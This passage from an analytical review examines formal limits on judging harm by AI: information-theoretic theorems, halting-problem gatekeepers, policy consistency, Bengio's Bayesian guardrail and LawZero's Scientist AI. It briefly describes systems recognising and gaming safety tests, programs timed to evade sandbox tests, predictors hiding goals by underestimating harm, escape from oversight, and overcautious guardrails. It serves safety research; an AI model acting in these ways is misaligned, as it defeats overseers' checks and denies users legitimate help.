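Information theory alone shows only that *I*(*O*;*I*) ≤ *H*(*O*). The two sides are equal whenever the specification's verdict settles the correct answer in every case. The proof relies on externality to rule this out, but externality doesn't do so. Suppose a café wants to identify cups of water above 60 °C, and half of its cups are that hot. The temperature of the water is external to any rule about it. But with an accurate thermometer, the rule "flag the cup if the thermometer reads above 60 °C" is right every time, so both sides of the inequality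 are 1 bit. A specification can therefore answer a particular question in every case even though it can't describe everything about the world.

Young's definitions make the problem worse. The paper treats ground truth as a function that labels each possible state "harmful" or "not harmful". A function always gives the same answer for the same state, and nothing in the set-up prevents a specification from computing this one. Harm may be too complicated for anyone to write the function down, but that would be a fact about harm that externality can't establish.

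A later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), restricts the theorem to concepts with *H*(*O*) > 0. This fixes a small error: if no case were harmful, both sides would be zero and the strict inequality would be false. The paper also calls the theorem a direct consequence of the data processing inequality, which states that processing information can't add to it. A judge can't learn more about a patient from a summary of a medical file than the file contains. But a good summary may keep everything relevant, so this principle also gives "less than or equal" and leaves perfect specifications possible.

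### When the meaning is unsettled

Young's second, more promising idea is to measure how much people disagree about what "harm" means, using semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution of meanings. If half of people take harm to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. It would be zero if everyone meant the same thing.

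Young conjectures that if semantic entropy is above zero, no formal system can guarantee that it matches ground truth. The supporting argument assumes that the correct verdict has at least as much entropy as the meaning. This can't be true in general, because a yes-or-no verdict has at most 1 bit of entropy and the example has 1.5 bits of semantic entropy. Different meanings can also lead to the same verdict. For example, a severe beating is harmful on all three meanings because it injures the victim, distresses them and costs them wages.

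Two further conjectures rest on well-known theorems:

- An agent can't fully trust its own criteria for harm. Young appeals to Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. That is a limit on self-certification, and it doesn't stop other people from testing the agent.
- No finite learning process can produce a complete model of an ambiguous concept. Young appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm beats the others when averaged over every possible pattern. Real concepts aren't drawn evenly from every possible pattern, and Young accepts that learning can reduce the uncertainty.

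The best defence of Young's theorem starts from a different case, in which a medical system must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even if the system could predict every outcome perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one person. If people's use of "harm" doesn't settle this, a complete description of the facts doesn't determine which choice is less harmful.

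With that premise, the data processing inequality does prove the theorem. Let *X* be everything there is to know about a case. A judge that works from *X* can't have more information about the verdict than *X* contains, so

*I*(*O*;*I*) ≤ *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*X*).

If the facts leave any uncertainty about the verdict, *H*(*O*|*X*) is above zero and the strict inequality follows. This argument doesn't apply to the café, because the facts about a cup include its temperature, which settles the verdict.

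The repaired theorem applies equally to people. Suppose 950 of 1,000 triage cases are clear and the other 50 are equally likely to go either way. Any judge will get 25 of those 50 wrong on average, whether it is a model, a written rule or an experienced doctor reading the same files. The limit is therefore no reason to prefer human judges, or to prefer a written policy to a learned one.

Each way of removing the uncertainty changes the question. A hospital could decide that its staff should always minimise total harm. A specification could then match that policy exactly, though critics might still say that the policy gets harm wrong. Or a panel's verdict could count as correct by definition, like the court's in Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, and a judge would then be predicting the panel's verdict. If Hart was right that some borderline cases have no correct answer until somebody decides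 them, a judge could also answer "unsettled" in those cases without making a mistake.

### What a gap of 0.4 bits allows

Young illustrates the gap with 1,000 medical triage scenarios in which *H*(*O*) is 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, so the system isn't perfect. Young also proposes the ratio *I*(*O*;*I*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of safety, which is 0.5 here. A system with that ratio can be right far more than half the time.

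Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For yes-or-no verdicts, the error rate *e* must satisfy

−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) ≥ *H*(*O*|*I*).

With 0.4 bits left over, the smallest possible *e* is about 7.9%. Young's figures therefore allow an accuracy of up to about 92%. (An entropy of 0.8 bits fits a set in which about 24% of the cases are harmful, so a judge that passed everything would score 76%.)

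The same figures also fit a judge that knows the right answer in 60% of cases and tosses a coin in the other 40%. It too leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty and has a ratio of 0.5, but its accuracy is 80%. It may still be the better system if it can tell which cases it doesn't know, because it could pass those to a human and be right about all the rest. A judge with a 7.9% chance of error on every verdict can't separate its cases this way.

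Young suggests that a higher ratio means a better aligned system and that organisations should have to keep their systems' ratios at an acceptable level. This would be a mistake with the ratio as it stands. A judge that got every case wrong would score a perfect 1, because reversing its verdicts would give the right answers. The ratio also depends on how common harmful cases are. For a judge that classifies 95% of harmful cases and 95% of harmless ones correctly, it is about 0.71 when half the cases are harmful and 0.46 when 1% are.

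Measuring the ratio is also harder than Young's example suggests. Young proposes estimating *H*(*O*) from how much people disagree about labels, but the two are different. If half the cases are harmful and everybody agrees on which half, *H*(*O*) is 1 bit and there is no disagreement. People might also disagree about every case in a set where the correct label is always "harmless", so *H*(*O*) is 0. A study of disagreement could help estimate how much the facts leave undetermined, which is the quantity used in the repaired theorem.

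### Harm and the halting problem

A separate group of results would hold even if everybody agreed on a precise definition of harm. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. If somebody had written such a checker, they could also write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

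Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no checker can correctly decide whether every program is harmful. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then does something harmful if it finishes. This program is harmful exactly when the computation finishes, so a perfect checker for harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof works for any harmful act, so a better definition of harm wouldn't help.

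The usual reply is that a problem with no general solution can have many easy cases. A program that contains no instruction to delete files, and can't call or write another program that does, will never delete a file. Developers can also refuse to run any program that they don't know to be safe.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out in detail what such a policy can achieve. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can take as long as it likes, but it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

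| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If someone sees a program open the safe after 500 steps, others can verify this by running it for 500 steps. But a program that has kept the safe closed for a million steps might open it on the next one. To check secrecy, the gatekeeper compares two runs of the program with different secrets. If one run has published less than the other so far, it may have stopped, which would reveal something about the secret, or it may just be slower. A program that has answered every request so far may fail to answer the next, and one that hasn't answered a request yet may still do so.

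The "no" entries mean that no method works for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to certify, but Pérez-Acle gives a short, readable one that isn't. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A human reviewer would be no better placed than a machine to approve this program.

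Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper can never certify. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, because the certificate would lead the program to open the safe, making it unsafe. So the search never ends, the safe stays closed, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's rulebook. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple gatekeepers, and no gatekeeper certified the program built for it.

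One practical lesson is to write rules for which evidence can confirm compliance. "Publish a signed statement before acting" is such a rule, because nothing a program does after complying can undo its compliance. Evidence cannot confirm compliance with "Never cause harm", or with Asimov's requirement that a robot never allow harm through inaction, since that requirement imposes an open-ended duty to act.

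### Time limits and cautious lists

Real systems limit how long a program may run, which makes the problem solvable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the forbidden operation has no effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run a faster checker on itself and then use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

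In a simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote one of these programs against each of eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right about the program written against it. The other seven were faster, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and they were wrong at every time limit. A learned judge that reads code and answers quickly must therefore make mistakes, or decline to answer, on some programs.

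But a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Let *P* be the set of programs that it may allow and *O* the smaller set that it is obliged to allow (not the *O* in Young's theorem). It needs only a set *A* that contains all of *O* and stays inside *P*:

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

If a machine can decide what belongs to *A*, the gatekeeper can meet all its obligations without admitting anything forbidden. For example, the gatekeeper might have to admit every program that only loads a number and returns it. These programs are all safe, and a simple check of the code can identify them. Linux similarly admits programs that extend its core only if it can prove they are safe.

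The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on models small enough for a computer to work out the right answer in every case. A list that admitted only models with no forbidden operation anywhere never admitted an unsafe one, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three states to five.

The same approach could help with ordinary judgements of harm, although the theorem is about programs. A chatbot's filter has to allow soup recipes and refuse instructions for nerve gas. Between these are requests that reasonable people would disagree about, and a developer could accept either verdict on them. The filter would then need to be right only about the two ends, which is much easier than finding the exact boundary of harm. Somebody would still have to decide which requests belong in the middle, and an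 overcautious developer could put far too many there.

### How often do the hard programs turn up?

The proofs depend on programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, with between 4 and 24 instructions, and ran each for a limited number of steps. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

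Secrecy was harder to test. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected a small share of compliant programs, at most 0.37%. Pérez-Acle examined the rejected programs and found that each published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret. Whenever the test stopped, one run had published more than the other, so the program seemed to be leaking.

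These results suggest that the impossibility proofs matter little for programs that nobody designed to cause trouble. But random strings of instructions aren't much like the programs that people and AI systems write. Real programs often wait for a date or an input before acting, so they may delay a violation far more often than random ones do. An attacker who knows how long the test lasts can deliberately choose a program that waits until it ends. A low error rate on typical programs therefore gives little assurance against someone looking for the exceptions.

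Pérez-Acle also states that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". The gatekeeper has an exact rule but can't apply it to every program. By contrast, Young's triage system could correctly predict everything that will happen and still be unable to determine which outcome is more harmful.

### Checking that a policy is consistent

A third kind of result is about time. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025), an AI system has to check whether its written principles have any consistent interpretation. Each ambiguous term has two possible readings, and constraints rule out some combinations. Young's example has three terms:

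- "Helpful" means giving users what they request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means not sharing data externally or not recording conversations.

If a system is to give users what they request, privacy can't mean "not recording", because good answers need the conversation history. Correcting misconceptions requires "helpful" to mean acting in users' "best interests", because users may not have asked for corrections.

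The three terms have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of readings, and 5 of them satisfy both constraints. So the principles are consistent, but that doesn't determine which combination their author intended. Some of the five allow the system to record conversations and others don't. Young recognises this and proposes a stricter test, which the principles pass only if all the consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. When they disagree, Young thinks the system should stop or ask a person.

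With *n* terms there are 2^*n* combinations, so trying each one soon becomes impractical. Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof translates a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about ambiguous terms. In 3-SAT, a computer must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Each variable becomes an ambiguous term, and each condition becomes a constraint on three terms. (The constraints in Young's example link only two terms at a time,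 and fast methods for problems of that kind have existed for decades.)

Young draws a practical test from this result. If a system responds quickly to a complicated set of principles, it can't have checked them completely, because NP-hard problems typically take exponential time in the worst case. But NP-completeness alone doesn't prove that exponential time is necessary. That would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

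In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. According to *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026), a computer can solve 3-SAT with *n* variables and a proportional number of conditions in time 2^*O*(*n*/√log *n*), where *O* allows for a constant factor in the exponent. This time grows faster than any polynomial, so the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP (Root.cz, *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*). If P equals NP, a complete polynomial-time check of Young's principles exists, though it might be too slow to use.

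The refutation removes the main support for Young's exponential estimate but makes little practical difference, because the saving grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, √log *n* is 4 for about 65,000 variables and only 10 for 2^100. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) concludes that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems below about 2^6000 variables, which is more ambiguous terms than any company's policy will ever have. A weaker hypothesis, which rules out any running time of 2^*O*(*n*^(1−*ε*)) for a fixed *ε* above zero, also remains plausible. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* and show that it can replace the old hypothesis in the usual kind of hardness proof.

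The response-time test was weak even before October. A policy with 20 two-way ambiguities has about a million combinations of readings, which a computer can check in well under a second if the constraints are simple. Developers can also check a policy once before release and tell the system which readings they intend. The system then applies those readings to each request instead of searching for a consistent set.

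Young replies that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for inputs that make a system fail, and suggests that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) may be examples. The analogy is loose, because a user can choose a confusing prompt but usually can't rewrite the policy, and a jailbreak may work simply because it is unlike anything in the model's training. Young's advice to write principles that overlap less, or that work as chains of simple "if this, then that" rules, is still useful, because such principles are easier to check for consistency and probably easier for people to follow.

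### What the proofs imply for ordinary cases

People who disagree about the meaning of harm would still agree about a request to a chatbot for ways to poison a neighbour's dog, so Young's repaired theorem doesn't limit how reliably a judge can recognise the harm. The judge also doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary program will do or search for a consistent reading of dozens of principles. The judge could still be wrong, but none of these proofs gives a reason to expect that.

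An AI system judging harm may have to predict what people will do with an answer, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a lethal dose. It can still estimate a probability from similar past cases, as a pharmacist would. The halting problem becomes relevant when an AI agent is about to run unrestricted code, and then time limits, sandboxes and lists of approved operations help more than a better definition of harm.

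Unclear meaning matters most for requests like the triage decision, where informed people would disagree even if they had all the facts. The proofs don't show how common such requests are. A judge that errs in one case in a million and a judge that errs in one case in three are both incomplete in Young's sense, but only the first would be safe to rely on.

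## Formal theory: bounding the probability of harm when its meaning is uncertain

Even without a complete account of harm, it may be possible to show that an action is probably safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the limit is too high. The system treats harm as a yes-or-no variable and considers many theories about when harm occurs, so developers don't have to write down a safety constraint.

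The guardrail checks each action as it comes up. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that ordinary safety tests are only spot checks, and that a system may recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

### Averaging and caution

In this proposal, a theory describes how the system's observations arise and gives the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Two theories can disagree about the facts, about what "harm" means, or about both. Each has a prior, its probability before the system has seen any data. Bayes' rule then gives its posterior, its probability in light of the data, which is proportional to

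prior × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Suppose a fitness app is about to recommend a hard first workout to a beginner. Three theories agree about how likely each kind of injury is, but not about what counts as harm:

| What counts as harm | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting injury | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Any injury that needs treatment | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
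| Any pain, including sore muscles | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.111, or about 11%. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a cautious but plausible theory, the one with the largest product. Here that is the third theory, so the guardrail's estimate is 90%. If the app blocks anything above 20%, it would allow the workout based on the average but block it based on the cautious theory. Blocking it seems overcautious, because an interpretation with a probability of only 10% would stop the app from recommending almost any exercise that leaves people sore.

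The same numbers can also describe uncertainty about facts. Suppose someone asks whether to take two medicines together. The first two theories imply that the combination is fairly safe, but the third implies that it causes a dangerous reaction 90% of the time. It seems right to block the advice until somebody knows more, but a guardrail that used the average would allow it. The guardrail can't distinguish this situation from the earlier one because it uses only the posteriors and the harm probabilities.

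Bengio and colleagues explain the cautious approach by imagining a committee whose members have equally plausible theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct member's, so it is a safe upper limit. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so each theory's estimate is multiplied by its posterior probability, which keeps a very implausible theory from determining the result in every case.

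### Why the limit eventually holds

The simplest version of the proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The list of theories may be infinite, but it must be possible to number them. It must include the true theory, with a prior above zero, and no two theories may give the same probabilities for the observations. The proof then has four steps:

1. Each observation multiplies the odds between the true theory and a rival by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that observation. On average, this favours the true theory. Suppose that 10% of workouts cause an injury and a rival theory puts the figure at 5%. If the rival starts out 100 times as probable, the true theory will typically catch up after about 220 workouts.
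2. With enough data, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, so it is larger than any other theory's.
3. Let *T* be the true theory and *C* the cautious one. Write *p* for a theory's posterior and *h* for the probability of harm under it. Then *p*(*T*)·*h*(*C*) ≥ *p*(*C*)·*h*(*C*) ≥ *p*(*T*)·*h*(*T*). The first inequality holds because *T* has the largest posterior, and the second because *C* has the largest product.
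4. Dividing by *p*(*T*) gives *h*(*C*) ≥ *h*(*T*). The cautious theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

Until the true theory has the highest posterior, the limit can be far too low. Suppose the three posteriors are 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01, and the third theory is true. Multiplying each posterior by that theory's probability of harm gives 0.0065, 0.017 and 0.009, so the second theory is now the cautious one. The guardrail reports a risk of 5% when the true risk is 90%. The theorem guarantees that this will eventually stop happening, but not how soon.

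The workout theories may also break one of the proof's assumptions. If the data record only what happened to people's bodies, all three theories predict the same data, and observing more workouts won't change their relative probabilities. To learn which meaning is right, the system needs data that depend on the meaning, such as people's verdicts about which outcomes were harmful.

### When the data depend on earlier decisions

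Real observations are rarely independent. A guardrail that blocks an action, for example, changes what the system observes next. For such data, Bengio and colleagues prove a different result, which requires only that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall very far, not that the true theory becomes the most probable one.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, a number that never rises on average if the data come from that theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a share ever reaches 20 times its starting price is at most 1 in 20. So if the true theory had a prior of 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior will never fall below 0.1/20, or 0.005.

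The guardrail therefore keeps every theory with enough support and uses the highest harm probability among them. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the running total up to and including it. In the workout example:

- If *α* is 0.2, the second theory stays, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. The third goes, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The estimated limit is 5%.
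- If *α* is 0.05, all three theories stay and the limit is 90%.

For the bound to be right at every moment with a probability of at least 95%, *α* must be less than 0.05 times the true theory's prior. If that prior is 0.1, *α* must be less than 0.005. Nobody knows which theory is true, so a developer has to guess how low its prior might be. A more cautious guess is lower and requires a smaller *α*, so the system keeps more theories and blocks more actions.

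This version suits disagreements about meaning better, because it allows different theories to predict the same data. Interpretations that no observation can distinguish stay on the list if they have enough support. However, the overcaution may then be permanent. In the workout example, more data about injuries would never remove the interpretation that counts soreness as harm. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

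### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, a standard exercise in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. There were ten options, each with ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features were valuable. An option's reward was the number of valuable features it had, plus random noise. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and updated these probabilities after each reward.

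If a reward was above a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. This level was about what the best option would pay on average, so the agent's aim of earning high rewards conflicted with safety, as profit sometimes does. An episode lasted at most 25 turns, and it also ended if a guardrail rejected every option. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails:

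- One guardrail cheated by using the true probability of an explosion. It prevented nearly all explosions when its threshold was low enough. With a threshold of 10% there were many, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to about a 93% chance of exploding.
- The guardrail that averaged over theories prevented explosions at low thresholds. At higher ones it allowed many and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
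- The guardrail designed for dependent data varied greatly with *α*. When *α* was close to 0 it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When *α* was close to 1 it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The guardrail designed for independent data was about as conservative as the other with a low *α*, although its assumptions were false here.

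A 95% guarantee in this game would require an *α* below about 0.00005, which is well into the overcautious range. With a large *α*, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding. So the results don't show that a cautious theory balances safety and usefulness better than a simple average with a low threshold.

The game was also an easy case because the true theory was on the list, the computer could calculate every posterior exactly, and an explosion was a precisely defined event. The experiment tested how the guardrails handle uncertainty about facts, but not uncertainty about what harm means.

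### What the bound assumes

If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior may never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the system considers only the theories that it lands heads 70% or 30% of the time. A run of heads makes the first theory look nearly certain, then a run of tails does the same for the second, and this continues forever.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the proposal, argues that nobody can check this assumption independently. You would need to have already solved much of the safety problem to know that the list includes a theory that describes the world accurately wherever harm is possible. The note adds that if the assumption fails, not even an approximate guarantee remains. This is slightly overstated, because Bengio and colleagues point out that the posterior will still concentrate on the theories closest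 to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and a theory could predict nearly all of them well and still greatly underestimate a rare harm. The note is therefore right that the limit on harm no longer follows.

The posteriors are hard to calculate in practice because there are far too many possible theories about the real world to list. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the posteriors and find cautious theories quickly. Bengio expects these estimates to become more accurate with more computing power, which could improve safety. But trained networks make mistakes, and an AI agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

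Finally, the data must contain information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to collect such data to future work. They describe one way collection can go wrong. Under one theory, *H* is 1 when harm occurs. Under another, *H* is 1 when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data and their relative odds stay the same. Once a record is wrong, the data favour the second theory. The same would happen with human labels if labellers consistently overlooked some kind of harm, because a theory about what labellers say would then predict the data better than a theory about harm.

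### What would a true theory of harm be?

The true theory of the workout would have to include the correct injury rates and the correct meaning of "harm". If people mean different things by the word, it isn't obvious what the correct meaning is.

If a panel's verdicts count as correct, as the court's do in Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, the true theory is the one that describes what the panel would say. The guardrail then limits the probability that the panel would call an action harmful.

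If the labels come from many people, the theory that predicts them best will describe a mixture of what those people mean by harm. Suppose that 30% of labellers count soreness as harm, and a workout is certain to cause soreness and nothing else. With enough labels, the system could give the true theory a probability near 1 and still report a 30% probability of harm. This 30% is the share of labellers who count soreness as harm, not the chance that something bad will happen. A developer might reasonably accept a 30% chance that a labeller would object but not a 30% chance of a serious injury, so the two need different thresholds.

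The established use of "harm" may not settle some cases, such as Young's triage example. Then no theory that gives a definite answer is true, and the assumption fails. Keeping several interpretations doesn't necessarily help. In the triage example, minimising total harm and minimising the worst harm to any one person require different choices, so a cautious guardrail that gives weight to both views could block both options. That would leave all six patients untreated. The method works best when doing nothing is safe, as in the bandit game, where blocking every option only ended the episode.

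### Scientist AI: separating claims from facts

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025, is working on a system called Scientist AI. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the Canadian and German governments are funding the next stage of this work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the system.

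The approach centres on a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with a language model, which returns the probability of the next word. People often write false things, so a model can predict their words very well without indicating what is true.

The training data would therefore separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, without stating that it is. Bengio and colleagues describe what the software for this sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

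The predictor must then consider the truth of each claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. A harm label would become "this annotator said that the workout is harmful". The predictor would have to estimate the probability that the workout is harmful, and compare this explanation with others, such as that the annotator misread the question. Scientist AI could in principle conclude that most of its labels are wrong, whereas an ordinary learned judge learns to reproduce them. For operations on newborn babies, it could treat the stress hormone measurements as facts and the doctors' assurances as claims.

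This depends on two assumptions about meaning, which Bengio and colleagues support with informal arguments but don't prove:

- Theories that explain claims by facts will do better than theories about claims alone. One fact about a chemical can explain what many authors wrote about it in different languages, whereas a theory without that fact has to explain each remark separately.
- With enough data and computation, the predictor will understand statements as people intend them. If a statement is ambiguous, the predictor shouldn't confidently rule out the intended meaning unless the data justify it.

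The first argument is convincing for chemistry but less so for harm. Many people may call an action harmful because it is harmful, or because they had similar upbringings or follow the same written policy. If these explanations fit the labels equally well, the data give the predictor little basis for connecting the statement "this is harmful" with anything beyond what people say.

Bengio and colleagues accept that some claims may have no definite truth value. People who disagree about whether moral statements can be true can still agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong", so the predictor can learn from the remark without an answer to that question. But the accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Even if moral claims are among them, Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor will discover the moral truth.

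Current data seldom settle whether harm will happen in the future, so in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio suggests asking about its probability instead. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is already true or false, because the prior and the data determine that probability. With enough computation, the predictor could learn to answer such questions correctly. The answers would describe what the data support under the predictor's understanding of "harm", so they would be no better than that understanding.

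Bengio says he can't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved statements drift during training. He suggests checking them against what an ordinary language model would say. Bengio and colleagues propose further tests, such as whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question. These tests would catch many errors, but they could all miss a misunderstanding that the language model shares, or one that persists when a question is translated.

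### Comparing an answer with silence

Designers choose a harmful event, *H*, and describe it in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate two probabilities of *H*, one if the system gives the answer and one if it gives none. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

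In LawZero's example, a user enters a statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% probability to the statement. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that revealing this figure would cause a harmful event, so the system returns no prediction. If the chance of a harmful event without an answer were 1%, revealing the figure would raise the log-odds of one by about 3.7.

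Log-odds are much more sensitive to changes in small probabilities than to changes in probabilities near 50%. A rise from 1% to 2% increases them by 0.70, but a rise from 40% to 41% increases them by only 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that caused the first rise and release one that caused the second, although each adds one expected case of harm per 100 uses. Treating the two answers differently seems hard to justify if the harms are equally serious.

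Scientist AI's guardrail also treats uncertain meanings differently from the cautious guardrail, because its predictor estimates a single posterior probability averaged over theories. For the workout, it would ideally report about 11%, not 90%. An unusual interpretation still raises the estimate but no longer determines it alone. Scientist AI may therefore be less overcautious, but its estimate is no longer an upper limit on the true risk. Bengio and colleagues rely on a conservative threshold to make up for errors.

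Comparing an answer with silence avoids blaming the system for harm that would happen anyway. It also helps when silence is dangerous. If a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed pills, good advice lowers the probability of harm, so the guardrail should release it. But when the system is unsure, the approach treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

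### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns hidden goals. They worry that training might produce a predictor that deliberately underestimates harm to bring about some outcome. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than an acceptable amount, compared with never answering. The theorem says that

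probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *E* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training error. *E* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *E* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect *E* to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. Their examples of *H* include:

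- The system escapes human oversight, for instance by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring.
- One actor gains more than a specified amount of money, computing power or political influence.
- A chatbot causes severe mental illness in a certain number of users who were healthy at first.

In the chatbot example, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

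Independence would be a poor assumption for errors about meaning. If the predictor had learned that emotional dependence isn't a form of harm, that one misunderstanding could produce all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with other things the predictor has learned. They may be right about misunderstandings that no person shares, but they are less likely to be right about those that are common in the training data.

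Nobody can calculate *E* or *R* directly. Experiments that found many dangerous predictors could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low, but failing to find them wouldn't show that the value is right. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues' theorem also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and from people who deliberately misuse accurate answers. It also doesn't show that the data reveal every important hazard. If a new solvent causes cancer but nothing in the data suggests it, a predictor that reports a low risk is honest and counts as safe. The theorem leaves out most of the ways an ordinary judge of harm goes wrong, so it is much better evidence that a predictor wouldn't scheme than that its judgements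 of harm would be correct.

### Other objections and replies

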